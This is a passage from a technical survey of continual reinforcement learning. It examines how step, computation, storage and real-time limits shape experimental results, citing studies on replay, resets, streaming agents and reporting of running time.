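Mistaking a time limit for an ending can also make replay look worse than it is. As an agent improves, it runs out of time in different places and more or less often, so the "endings" stored in its buffer go out of date. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world with a limit of 200 steps, using 30 seeds. Larger replay buffers seriously damaged learning when the agent treated time limits as endings. When it bootstrapped correctly, it learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference. An experimenter comparing replay with other ways of reducing forgetting could easily blame replay for a problem caused by mishandled time limits.

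The episode limit also caps some scores. Four of COOM's eight games with different goals measure how long the agent survives, so an agent that lasts until the limit gets the same score whether it would have died a moment later or survived ten times as long.

### How frequent resets help

Short episodes also mean frequent resets. Sharma and colleagues tested how much a standard algorithm depends on these resets in two simulated tasks, a cheetah running and a fish swimming to a target. They reset the training environment at intervals ranging from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, but always tested the policy for 1,000 steps. In both tasks, performance fell substantially as resets became rarer.

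In theory, the cheetah shouldn't have needed resets, since it runs on an endless plain and can always keep practising. Sharma and colleagues attributed the problem to bootstrapping. Each estimate depends on the next, and without an ending the chain can be 100,000 steps long, so errors build up. They let the cheetah keep running but treated every 1,000th step as an ending in the learning update, which broke the chain and essentially fixed the problem.

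The repair is the mistake that Pardo and colleagues warn against, but here it did little harm. To an agent that can't observe elapsed time, an ending every 1,000 steps looks roughly like a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending on each step. For the robot that earns 1 per step, this lowers the estimated value from 100 to about 91. With an ending every 300 steps, it would be about 75. A small, steady error in the estimates may be acceptable in exchange for stable learning, but the error grows as episodes get shorter.

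The same repair did not help the fish. Once it reaches its target, it has to swim away before it can practise again, and a reset would have done that for it. Sharma and colleagues also measured the benefit of resets on their robot tasks. One agent had resets about a thousand times as often as the others, which had them only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The figures are success rates of the final policy:

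| Task | Frequent resets | Rare resets, standard algorithm | Rare resets, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing a mug to a marked place | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Closing a door | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Inserting a peg | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

When resets became rare, the success rate on peg insertion fell from perfect to almost zero. Sharma and colleagues suggest that resets keep an agent near the starting position and the goal, where practice is most useful. Without them, the gripper in the mug task drifted into the corners of the table, and the peg got stuck around the box it was supposed to go into. On the mug task, however, all three methods designed for rare resets did better than the agent with frequent resets. With only five runs each, the difference could be due to chance.

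Resetting a simulator takes almost no effort, but on a real robot a person may have to put everything back in place. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a reset every few hours or days may be reasonable, or one every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. At that rate a robot would get between one and ten resets in a Continual World phase of a million steps, compared with 5,000 for the simulated arm.

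## Why computation is limited

A step limit controls how much experience an agent gets, but not how much computation it uses to learn from that experience. An agent with unlimited memory and processing could store every step and train a new network on the whole record whenever new data arrived. As Kumar et al. point out, this would avoid both forgetting and loss of the ability to learn. The agent could also train a separate network for each task and never change the old ones. If a test allows either strategy, an agent can get a perfect forgetting score just by using more memory and computation.

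### The price of never forgetting

A Continual World run lasts 20 million steps. An agent that retrained after every step, making one pass over all its past data, would process about 200 trillion examples, compared with about 2.6 billion for the fine-tuning baseline. Doubling the length of the run would double the baseline's computation but quadruple the retraining agent's. Retraining only once every thousand steps would reduce the agent's computation by a factor of a thousand, but it would still quadruple each time the run length doubled.

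With one network per task, storage grows by the same amount for each new task. If the experimenter tells the agent which task it is on, computation per step doesn't grow, because only one network runs at a time. Otherwise, the agent has to choose a network itself. Kumar et al. describe a design in which another network scores every stored network and picks the highest-scoring one, so the computation needed to choose grows with the number of networks. Because the networks share nothing, learning earlier tasks also can't help with later ones.

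The store-everything argument holds only if training on all the data at once works well, which isn't always true in reinforcement learning. In Continual World, an agent that trained on all ten tasks simultaneously did worse than PackNet, which learned them in sequence. Unlimited computation also can't make up for missing experience. An agent that never discovered how to close a window has no successful attempts to replay, and old data can mislead an agent once the rules change. A test without a computation limit can therefore measure exploration and adaptation, but it is weak evidence of how well an agent's design deals with forgetting.

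### When storage is cheap

Many tests of continual learning restrict how many old examples a program may keep. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) argues that this limits the wrong resource. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of CLEAR, a large collection of images for continual learning, costs no more than 6 cents a month. A single training run on it, with about 300,000 updates, costs around $100.

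Storage is just as cheap for Continual World. Each step produces 29 numbers, with 12 for the observation, four for the action, one for the reward and 12 for the next observation. At four bytes per number, 20 million steps take up about 2.3 gigabytes, which would cost about 5 cents a month at the same price. Images need far more space, and COOM's designers left Perfect Memory out of some comparisons because of storage.

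A limit on computation per step prevents an agent from retraining on all its stored data, even if storage is free. Near the end of a Continual World run, for example, Perfect Memory draws 512 examples for each update from a record of almost 20 million steps, so going through the record once would take about 39,000 updates.

A computation limit restricts how much of the past an agent can use for each decision, but it doesn't limit storage itself. Kumar et al. concede that an agent could in principle keep its entire history and look up a few entries at each step, but they argue that finding the relevant entries takes more work as the memory grows, by an amount that depends on how the agent organises it. However, an agent that picks old examples at random doesn't need to search. An experimenter who also wants to restrict how much an agent keeps has to set a separate limit.

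Extra storage may not improve online performance much. Kumar et al. compared an agent that could store a million examples with one that could store only 1,000, in an experiment with scrambled images of digits where one task kept returning between new ones. The agent with the smaller memory quickly forgot a task that never returned, while the other remembered it, but the two had similar average accuracy on incoming images.

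One likely reason is that both agents stored a random sample of everything they had seen. Half of the stream came from the recurring task, so about half of each memory did too. Even the agent with the small memory kept plenty of examples of the only old task it would need again. A final test on all the tasks would have favoured the larger memory.

### Maximising reward within a limit

Kumar et al. propose a single objective for continual learning, in which the designer maximises the agent's average reward over an unlimited lifetime, subject to a limit on computation per time step. Sharma and colleagues call this average reward continuing policy evaluation. If the average never converges, the objective uses the lowest level that the average keeps returning to.

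Kumar et al. leave the limit unspecified because the resource that runs out first depends on the hardware and the agent. It could be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors. In most of their analysis, they assume a single processor that can do a fixed number of arithmetic operations per step.

One example is a program that predicts the next day's electricity price and has a weekly computing budget. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of updates, so on the same budget, a network twice as large gets half as many updates. If the network is large enough, retraining it from scratch every day would exceed the budget.

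A common solution is to train a new network each month on the previous twelve months of data. The computation needed each month stays fixed, but the program discards the old network's training and can't learn anything that takes more than a year of data. Under the proposed objective, a designer would compare this program with one that keeps updating the same network on the same compute budget, and choose whichever predicts better in the long run.

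Like other scores based on online reward, this objective doesn't measure remembering separately. But an agent can get more reward by learning which knowledge it will need and when. For example, an assistant might learn that questions about ice cream return every summer. With unlimited memory and processing, it could keep everything and wouldn't have to choose what to remember.

### What a limited memory costs

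Kumar et al. use information theory to work out how much an agent loses by not remembering everything. They call everything the agent carries from one step to the next, including its weights and any stored examples, its *agent state*, U_t. The agent's *information capacity* is the most information this state can hold.

Suppose the agent's job is to predict what it will observe next, and it makes the best possible use of its state. Any remaining error, compared with an agent that remembers its full history, comes from useful information that its state lacks. If the process is statistically steady and each new input is independent of the past, the long-run error is the sum of two parts:

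- forgetting = I(future; U_{t−1} | U_t, O_t)
- implasticity = I(future; O_t | U_t)

O_t is the latest observation, and I(A; B | C) is the information B gives about A when C is already known. Forgetting is useful information that was in the old state but is in neither the new state nor the latest observation. Implasticity is useful information in the latest observation that the agent failed to take in.

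This measure of forgetting differs from the drop in a test score because losing a skill that will never be needed again counts as zero. The two kinds of error are also in the same units, so a designer can judge whether reducing one is worth increasing the other.

An example from Kumar et al. shows how limited capacity causes error. At each step the agent sees a 0 or a 1 and predicts the next one. The digit changes with a fixed probability p, which the agent doesn't know. Suppose p is 0.2 in nine environments out of ten and 0.8 in the tenth. An agent with unlimited memory soon learns whether p is 0.2 or 0.8. It then predicts no change in the first case and a change in the second, and is right 80% of the time in both.

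Now suppose the agent can carry only one bit from step to step. Its best strategy is to store the latest digit and always predict that the next digit will match it. This is right 80% of the time in the common environments and 20% in the rare one, or 74% on average. Its regret compared with the unlimited agent is 0.06 per step, and more experience will not reduce it.

All of this agent's error comes from forgetting. It takes in each new digit completely but has to overwrite the previous one, so it can't compare the two to see whether the digit just changed, which would be a clue to p. If the agent gave probabilities instead of a single guess, the loss would be about 0.10 bits per prediction. With three more bits of memory, it could keep a counter from 0 to 7 that goes up when the digit changes and down when it doesn't. Predicting a change whenever the counter is at 4 or above would cut the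 regret to about 0.002.

Both kinds of error appear in another example, in which an agent tracks a drifting quantity by moving its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each noisy reading. The agent's limited capacity makes the stored estimate imprecise. Raising α makes the agent learn more from each new reading but lose more of what it learned from earlier ones. The best α is smaller when the quantity drifts more slowly, and it doesn't depend on the agent's capacity.

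This analysis covers only prediction tasks in which the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next, and it assumes the agent makes ideal use of what it has stored. Real networks fall short of that ideal. Kumar et al. note that they typically use only a fraction of their physical capacity to retain information from data, so counting an agent's weights doesn't give its information capacity. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) also limits information instead of computer memory, because this makes the problem precise enough to solve, and derives the best way to allocate limited capacity in one simple class of prediction problems.

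### A world too big to store

In the digit example, p never changes, yet the one-bit agent has to replace what it knows at every step. Sutton, Koop and Silver made a similar point about learning algorithms in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007). An algorithm *converges* if it settles on one solution and *tracks* if it keeps adjusting to whatever works best at the moment. They showed that tracking can beat every converging algorithm even on a problem whose rules never change, and found the same advantage in computer Go.

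Suppose electricity costs 40 for half of every year and 80 for the other half, and a program can store only one number. If it always stores 60, it is wrong by 20 every day. If it stores yesterday's price instead, it is wrong by 40 on two days a year and right otherwise, for an average error of about 0.2. A program with room for both prices and access to the date could learn them once and then stop learning. Kumar et al. describe a similar case in which a small network can't store the pricing patterns of two seasons and has to relearn each one when it returns.

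The *big world hypothesis*, associated with a 2024 paper by Javed and Sutton, is that the world is always bigger than the agent. An agent may not have room for the best fixed solution, so it should keep adapting an approximate one to its current situation. On this view, some forgetting is desirable because it makes room for knowledge that is more useful now. A faster computer wouldn't remove the problem if the world is still far more complex than anything the computer can represent.

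*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more basic reason why an agent can't store everything. An agent that is part of its world must be smaller than the world, so it can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it. Kumar et al. say that an agent with unlimited resources could do perfect Bayesian inference, which starts with many possible descriptions of the world and rules out those that don't fit the evidence. But an agent inside the world doesn't have room for even one complete description.

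Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a finite part of an unbounded computation, like a patch of cells on the infinite grid of Conway's Game of Life, so its capacity is limited without anyone setting a budget. The agent's goal is *interactivity*, which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

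The proof depends on choosing interactivity as the agent's goal. In practice, Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with a frozen copy. An agent that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy, so it scores zero by definition. The theorem doesn't show that an agent pursuing ordinary reward must keep learning in every big world.

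A test environment can be large compared with the agent, even though it can't be unlimited in size. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) criticises existing artificial tests for changing in unnatural ways and for poorly matching the idea of a small agent in a big world. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) offers a test environment in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, and one version produces an endless stream of new tasks. The environment's memory use stays constant, so it takes few computing resources to run. Techniques for preserving the ability to learn helped the agents tested in it, but having the agents build an internal summary of what they had seen helped most.

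### A fixed budget for image classifiers

Prabhu and colleagues tested what happens when computation is limited but storage is not. Their programs classified images that arrived in 20 batches, called time steps. All the programs used the same type of network, already trained on ImageNet1K, a standard collection of 1.2 million images.

In two of the tests, another 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes arrived at 60,000 per time step, either in random order or a group of classes at a time. The original images stayed in storage, and the programs had to recognise both old and new classes. In the third test, about 580,000 photographs of landmarks arrived at 29,000 per time step, in the order people uploaded them.

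The programs could store every image, but they could make only 400 updates per time step in the ImageNet tests and 100 in the landmark test. Each update used 1,500 images, so the ImageNet budget covered 600,000 images per time step. This was equal to 40% of the stored images at the fifth time step and 25% at the last.

The baseline was simple replay, which trained on random stored images with equal numbers from each class. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with several more elaborate approaches. One was *distillation*, which penalises the network for departing from an older copy's outputs, much as behavioural cloning does in reinforcement learning. Running the older copy takes extra computation, so the distillation methods got only two thirds as many updates. The table compares simple replay with one of the best of them:

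| Test | Updates per time step, replay | Updates per time step, distillation | Accuracy, replay (%) | Accuracy, distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random order | 400 | 267 | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet, classes in groups | 400 | 267 | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Landmarks, by upload date | 100 | 67 | 35.7 | 26.4 |

The differences on ImageNet were small, but on landmarks simple replay led by more than nine points. Methods that used computation to choose which stored images to replay also did worse than random choice, because they had only enough left for half as many updates. Training only on the newest images took little computation, but the network completely forgot the original ImageNet classes.

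Prabhu and colleagues then varied the budget in the landmark test. Simple replay finished 11.41 points ahead of the same distillation method with 40 updates per time step, and 3.85 points ahead with 400, which is enough for about one pass through all the stored images at each time step. They take the smaller gap as strong evidence that distillation did badly because computation was limited.

Simple replay was ahead at every budget tested, though the size of its lead varied with the budget. Unlike most earlier experiments, this one limits computation but not storage. Distillation is most useful when a program can't keep its old data, so unlimited storage may account for part of simple replay's advantage. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary the storage and computation limits independently.

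Training only part of the network also reduces computation. Updating just the final layer takes little enough computation to allow three times as many updates. In the landmark test, this method finished 23.73 points behind training the whole network, but only 9.45 points behind when both started from a network with much more extensive earlier training. The best use of a budget therefore depends on how much the network has learned before the test.

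### Which resource should the test limit?

These results don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. In Continual World, Perfect Memory also replays everything it has stored, yet it performed poorly even though its updates were larger than fine-tuning's. The correct label for a photograph of a landmark doesn't change, whereas in reinforcement learning the target for a stored step depends on the agent's own estimates of future reward, which change as it learns. Simple replay may therefore be a much weaker baseline for a robot arm than for an image classifier, regardless of the compute budget.

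Computation may also matter less when experience is scarce. Kumar et al. focus on complex environments with abundant data, and they acknowledge that extra computation has diminishing returns when data is limited. A robot with one body may gather experience so slowly that its computer has time for extensive processing at each step. A generous computation budget is realistic in that case, so the main constraint is the step limit.

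Lewandowski et al. argue more generally that explicit limits can be arbitrary and hard to build into a problem, and may hold back the gains from larger agents, which have driven much of the progress in machine learning. Kumar et al. also want designs that improve as computers get faster. A low limit could favour a method that works well in a tiny network but gains little from a bigger one. Testing at several budgets would reveal this, if the largest is big enough for the more demanding methods to work properly.

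In some cases, memory is the tighter limit. A small device may run out of storage before it runs out of processing time, and privacy is a common argument for restricting what a program may keep. Meinert and colleagues want continual agents to work within declared limits on storage, model size and computation together. If only computation per step were limited, an agent that knows which task it is on could add a new network for every task and never forget anything.

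## Running time and environments that do not wait

An experimenter can limit running time by stopping the run after a set number of hours or by capping the computation per step. The experimenter can also let the environment keep moving at its own pace, so that an agent that takes too long to choose an action misses its chance to act. In an ordinary simulator, the agent is not penalized for slowness, because the environment waits for each action.

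Suppose an environment runs at 20 steps per second, or 50 milliseconds per step, and an agent needs 200 milliseconds to choose an action. If the simulator pauses while the agent chooses, the agent makes a million decisions in a million steps, which takes more than 55 hours. In real time, the same million steps last about 14 hours, and the agent makes only 250,000 decisions, one every four steps. Each decision is also based on an observation that is four steps old by the time the agent acts. The experimenter has to specify what happens on the other three steps. In the games used in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), the software applies a default action whenever the agent has not finished choosing.

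This can reverse the ranking of the two imaginary agents. Suppose the quick agent takes 50 milliseconds to decide and the retentive agent takes 200, and each learns only from its own decisions. In a phase of 100,000 steps, the retentive agent makes only 25,000 decisions and reaches a success rate of 0.2 instead of 0.8. Its final performance is 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the quick agent, even if acting late never causes an attempt to fail.

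### One step to choose an action

In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) gave the agent exactly one time step to choose each action. While the environment carries out action a_t, the agent chooses a_{t+1} using both the current state s_t and a_t. It needs a_t because that action helps determine the state in which a_{t+1} takes effect. The policy therefore has the form π(a_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

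They proved that this arrangement is equivalent to an ordinary turn-based problem in which every action takes effect one step late and the agent observes its previous action. An experimenter can therefore imitate a real-time test in a normal simulator by adding a one-step delay.

Ramstedt and Pal then tested soft actor-critic (SAC), the learning algorithm used in Continual World, on simulated robots, with eight runs per environment. SAC's returns were lower with the delay. The delay makes an action affect the reward one step later, so SAC needs two updates to learn an effect that it otherwise learns in one. Their algorithm, RTAC, estimates the value of a state together with the action in progress. RTAC learned faster than SAC when both faced the delay, and in four of the six environments it also beat SAC without the delay. They suggest that the second result came from merging the policy and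 value networks, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of handling the delay.

The one-step rule delays every agent's actions by the same amount. At 20 steps per second, an agent that needs 1 millisecond to choose an action acts just as late as one that needs 49. The experiment also did not account for learning time, since both algorithms made one update per step however long it took.

### Delay in acting and delay in learning

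*Action delay* is the time from an observation to the action based on it. *Learning delay* is the time from an experience to the resulting change in the policy. If one processor handles both acting and learning, slow learning also delays actions.

Suppose an environment runs at 20 steps per second, and an agent takes 20 milliseconds to choose an action and 100 milliseconds to make a learning update. If the agent learns before it acts, it responds after 120 milliseconds. If it acts first, it responds after 20 milliseconds, but the update keeps it busy, so it can still act on only every third step. With a second processor for learning, it can act on every step but completes only one update for every two steps.

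In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) used the act-first order on a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and moves the joystick. About 165 milliseconds, or about five frames at 30 frames per second, pass between an image appearing and the joystick responding, not counting the neural network's computation time. The agent chooses a new action every two frames and makes a learning update every four. Its score is the average reward over the whole run, including early mistakes. It learned all six games in runs of five and a half hours.

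When Javed and colleagues moved policies to a second robot of the same design, small physical differences between the robots lowered performance on every game. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball. The agent improved on the two games where they let it keep learning on the new robot.

Computation time can also affect what a robot observes. In *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a four-legged research robot, the software keeps every time step the same length by adjusting the wait between sending a motor command and reading the next observation. If the agent computes for longer, its action has less time to take effect before that observation.

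### How regret grows with delay

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, worked out what slowness costs compared with an agent that acts perfectly on every environment step. Let m be the length of an environment step, d the time between the agent's decisions, and c the time it takes to compute one decision. They split the regret after τ seconds into three parts, which in the worst case grow as follows:

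- learning and exploration: at least in proportion to √(τ/d)
- inaction: in proportion to (τ/d) × (d − m)/m
- delay: at least in proportion to (τ/d) × E[1 − p^⌈c/m⌉]

Here p measures the environment's predictability as the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation, and ⌈c/m⌉ is the number of steps that pass during the computation, rounded up.

For the agent that needs 200 milliseconds, d and c are both 0.2 seconds and m is 0.05. It makes five decisions per second and misses three steps for each, so the default action is used in 15 of every 20 steps. Regret from learning grows with the square root of time, so its average per second shrinks towards zero, while regret from inaction stays at the same amount per second however long the agent learns.

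The loss from the delay depends on the environment. If p is 1, the agent can predict exactly where it will be in four steps, so the delay causes no loss. The term in brackets is 0.04 when p is 0.99 and 0.34 when p is 0.9.

Riemer and colleagues remove the inaction by running several copies of the policy at staggered times. With four copies starting 50 milliseconds apart, the agent acts on every step, although each action is still based on an observation 200 milliseconds old. The number of copies needed rises roughly in proportion to the time one decision takes.

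The tests used Game Boy games running at the console's normal speed of 59.7 frames per second, with networks of 1 million to 1 billion parameters. In Tetris, agents with a single decision process did no better than random play, while agents with staggered processes kept scoring well with much larger networks. Results on Atari games were consistent with the delay term. Agents beat the human score in Krull, a predictable game, despite long delays, but struggled to stay at human level in Boxing, where the opponent behaves erratically.

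Staggering saves time by using more hardware. Each process had its own processor core, and the largest models needed several machines. In initial experiments, Riemer and colleagues also gave small networks the same delay as large ones, and the two performed similarly. So their results show that staggering keeps a slow network usable, but not that a larger network plays better.

*Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead addresses delay by changing the network itself. The layers compute in parallel, and extra connections let recent information skip some of them and reach the output sooner. The network's performance came close to that of an instantaneous network when each layer was fast enough, but the gap widened with slower layers or harder games.

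### A stream of data that does not wait

Learning delay can change a ranking even when the program takes no actions. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) tested image classifiers on a stream drawn from 39 million dated photographs. At each step, the program had to guess where 128 new photographs had been taken before it could train on them. The score was the average accuracy of these guesses, so it measured online performance.

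Ghunaim and colleagues set the speed of the stream to match simple replay, which makes one update per step on 128 new and 128 stored photographs. A method that needs k times as much computation finishes an update only every k steps. Meanwhile, it predicts with an old version of the network and skips the photographs it has no time to train on.

| Method | What it does beyond simple replay | Relative computation | Accuracy (%) |
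|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | – | 1 | 20.3 |
| ACE | Treats new and stored examples differently in the update | 1 | 19.4 |
| LwF | Distils from an older copy of the network | 1.33 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | Penalises changes to important weights | 2 | 16.1 |
| MIR | Selects which stored examples to replay | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS | Trains three copies to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.6 |
| GSS | Selects which examples to store | 6 | 9.1 |

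Accuracy fell as computation rose, except that MIR did worse than PoLRS, which uses more computation. To test whether skipped photographs explained the pattern, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed simple replay with extra updates until it skipped as many steps as each competitor. Simple replay lost accuracy but still beat all of them.

They also slowed the stream so that every method could train on every photograph. RWalk then overtook simple replay, but the two had equal data and unequal computation, because simple replay finished early and waited. When simple replay used the spare time for extra updates, it beat RWalk again and led GSS by 17 percentage points.

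This test delays methods only for the computation they use to learn. Every method predicts immediately, whatever the size of its network, and the delays are based on the number of arithmetic operations rather than measured running time. The effect could be larger in reinforcement learning, because an agent with an out-of-date policy also collects worse experience to learn from.

### Learning from each step once

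A *streaming* agent learns from each step as it arrives and then discards it. Early reinforcement learning algorithms worked this way, but the approach tends to fail with deep networks. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) cut the buffers of three standard algorithms to a single step and tested each on 58 Atari games or 50 control tasks. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, the median score was close to that of random play.

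Their remedy rescales observations and rewards, normalises the signals inside the network, and limits the size of each update. For each weight, the agent keeps a fading maximum of recent update sizes,

v_t = max(β v_{t−1}, |u_t|),

where u_t is the raw update and β, which is less than 1, sets how slowly the maximum fades. It then changes the weight by α × u_t / (v_t + ε), where α is the step size and ε is a tiny constant. Because v_t is never smaller than |u_t|, one surprising event can't move any weight by more than α. With a buffer, averaging over many examples would dampen the surprise. The agent also keeps a decaying trace of recent learning signals, so a reward can still affect its estimates for earlier actions. With one fixed setting per algorithm, these agents often performed about as well as standard ones with large buffers.

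Elsayed and colleagues also tested adaptation with a simulated four-legged robot on a floor that switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. Over 60 runs, their streaming agent did at least as well near the end of each visit to a floor as it had on its previous visit to that floor. SAC kept a million steps in its replay buffer, and its performance collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. Old data may explain the initial drop, but not a failure that continued after new data had filled the buffer. Smaller buffers didn't produce lasting recovery either.

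Streaming has a clearer advantage where memory is scarce. Storing a million images of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 1 gigabyte, but Elsayed and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong from such images on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of working memory. Over a 500,000-step run, its win rate rose from about 45% in the first 50,000 steps to 97% in the last 50,000.

Streaming agents, which don't store past experience, don't necessarily train faster than agents that do. In *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), a streaming agent took 19.5 hours to train on 40 million Atari frames with four processor cores, while DQN, a standard algorithm with a replay buffer, took 20.7 hours. Another streaming algorithm took almost 37 hours. The first streaming agent's software also used slightly more memory than DQN's, 1.13 gigabytes against 1.03.

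Streaming results on robots are mixed. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot in the usual way, then switched to streaming and disabled a leg, made the floor slippery or moved the goals. The best streaming versions reached much higher peak success rates than methods that learn from batches of recent steps, but an agent's peak stays the same even if its performance later collapses. In object-handling tasks, performance did decline over time.

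### Tests with a live clock

Recent tests run the same tasks with and without pauses to directly measure how much slow responses reduce performance. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six kinds of game to compare GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a decision model that took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

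Speed alone wasn't enough to get the best score. The fastest model took a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the best model took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62. In another experiment, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures between games and wrote instructions for it, which raised Jev's score to 24.19. The live clock doesn't count the time spent on this work because the games had stopped. In an environment that never stops, that time would count as learning delay.

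How much an agent's slowness matters also depends on the task. *AutoPILOT* (2026) introduces a set of games that separates those where an idle agent loses the game from those where it only loses time. The right amount of thinking can also vary from moment to moment. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose how long a planner should think, from one to four frames, while a fast policy kept acting. In a real-time version of Tetris, this scored 45.6, compared with 27.6 for the best fixed thinking time. In Pac-Man, the agent reacted quickly when a ghost was near and planned longer when the ghosts were far away.

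More time per task can also make memory less useful. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares a language model that carries its history through a sequence of research tasks with one that starts each task afresh. When the time limit per task rose from 15 minutes to 30 and then 60, the advantage of memory grew for the first solution but shrank for the final one. The smaller final advantage fits the pattern with longer phases, where an agent that has forgotten everything has time to relearn it, but there were only three repetitions at each limit.

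A live clock is impractical if a test covers months of an agent's life. *SCLATE* (2026) describes a clock that runs in real time while the agent is busy and otherwise jumps to the next scheduled event. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark from the six games above, offers a clock that advances with the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model generates. This removes the effect of a slow server, but the clock advances no more per token for a huge model than for a small one.

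### Which unit to count

A budget can limit several different quantities, and each leaves something out:

| Unit | What it leaves out | Designs it can favour |
|---|---|---|
| Clock seconds | How many processors run at once | Agents that spread their work over a lot of hardware |
| Arithmetic operations | Time spent moving data or waiting | Agents that make many small updates one after another |
| Updates per environment step | The size of the network and of each update | Large networks trained on large batches |
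| Parameters | Stored experience and repeated computation | Replay |
| Stored samples | The size of each sample and any extra weights | Streaming agents, or a separate network for every task |

Which of two agents appears to use more compute can depend on whether we count updates or examples. For example, the Physical Atari agent makes one update on 16 examples every four frames. A streaming agent that learned from every frame would make four times as many updates but process only a quarter as many examples.

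Wołczyk and colleagues measured the overheads of their methods in Continual World relative to the fine-tuning baseline:

| Method | Clock time | Parameters | Steps kept from earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.0 | None |
| EWC | 1.13 | 2.0 | None |
| PackNet | 1.15 | 1.5 | None |
| VCL | 1.28 | 4.0 | None |
| Perfect Memory | 2.20 | 1.0 | Up to 20 million |

PackNet needs 15% more time and 50% more parameters than fine-tuning. It takes slightly more time than EWC but adds fewer parameters. Perfect Memory adds no parameters, but its stored steps take up about 2.3 gigabytes. PackNet's extra numbers, which record the task each weight belongs to, take up only about 1 megabyte in a network this small. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that PackNet could store them more compactly. With twenty tasks, five bits per weight would be enough, which would cut the overhead from 50%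 to about 8% if a parameter normally takes 32 bits.

The 15% figure also doesn't show when PackNet needs the time. At the end of each task, it retrains the weights it has kept with 100,000 updates, about a tenth as many as it made during the task. A phase lasts around five hours, so retraining could take up to half an hour. The simulated arm waits during this time, but a robot at work would have to stop or carry on with its old policy until the new one was ready.

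Using extra processors can increase total computation much more than clock time. For one set of robot tasks, *Dream to Remember* reports about eight hours of training per stage on one graphics processor, plus 30 minutes on five processors to generate practice episodes for old tasks. Generating these episodes adds about 6% to the clock time but 31% to the processor hours.

### What clock time depends on

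The same program can meet a deadline on one machine and miss it on another. Muppidi and colleagues ran their planner on three types of graphics processor at 8 to 12 frames per second. The planner stayed well within its time limit on the H100 but failed at the fastest frame rates on the A40, where planning times varied most. A ranking based on runs on an A40 might therefore favour an agent that plans less.

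Running time also depends on the code and on what else the machine is doing. A programmer can often make the same algorithm several times faster, for instance by grouping calculations or avoiding unnecessary data copies. Wołczyk and colleagues ran three or four experiments at once on each machine, so runs may have slowed each other down. They give no error bars for the overheads, so the difference between EWC's 13% and PackNet's 15% may be noise.

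A slow simulator can also hide differences between agents' running times. If the simulator takes 90 milliseconds per step and the agent takes 10, doubling the agent's computation lengthens the run by only 10%. If the simulator took 1 millisecond, the increase would be 91%. *FlashSAC* (2026) addresses this by timing the environment separately from the agent's decisions and updates, and it runs every method on the same named processor and graphics card. Its total is the sum of the two times, so it doesn't reflect the time an agent could save by learning while the environment is moving.

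Checking a timing result therefore takes more than a hardware description. Liu and colleagues state that each Continual Bench run took 10 to 15 hours on one A100 GPU and 16 CPUs. Others can use these figures to plan a repeat, but can't tell from them how much of the time was spent on planning, learning or simulation.

Researchers who report running time should name the hardware, state how many processors each agent used and whether other jobs shared them, and provide the code with its software versions. They should give separate times for acting, learning, simulation and probes, along with a count of arithmetic operations, which can be compared across machines. They should also state whether the totals include earlier training. The *Dream to Remember* figures, for example, leave out the training of the original robot policy and of the model that generates the imagined practice episodes.

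For a real-time test, readers also need to know the step length, what happens when an action is late, and the share of deadlines the agent missed. Average response time can hide rare, long delays. An agent that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes 2 seconds once in every hundred decisions averages about 30 milliseconds. That is well within a 50-millisecond step, but each slow answer leaves the robot without a new decision for 40 steps.

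## Scoring agents by how much of the budget they use

Under a budget limit alone, agents that stay within the limit get no credit for using less of the budget. If a robot may make eight attempts at a task, it gets the same credit for succeeding on the first attempt as on the eighth. An experimenter can capture the difference by subtracting a penalty from the agent's score for each attempt.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) scored agents built on language models by how much of the budget they used. The tasks come from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the agent must work out a hidden rule for turning one grid of coloured cells into another.

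### Paying for mistakes and examples

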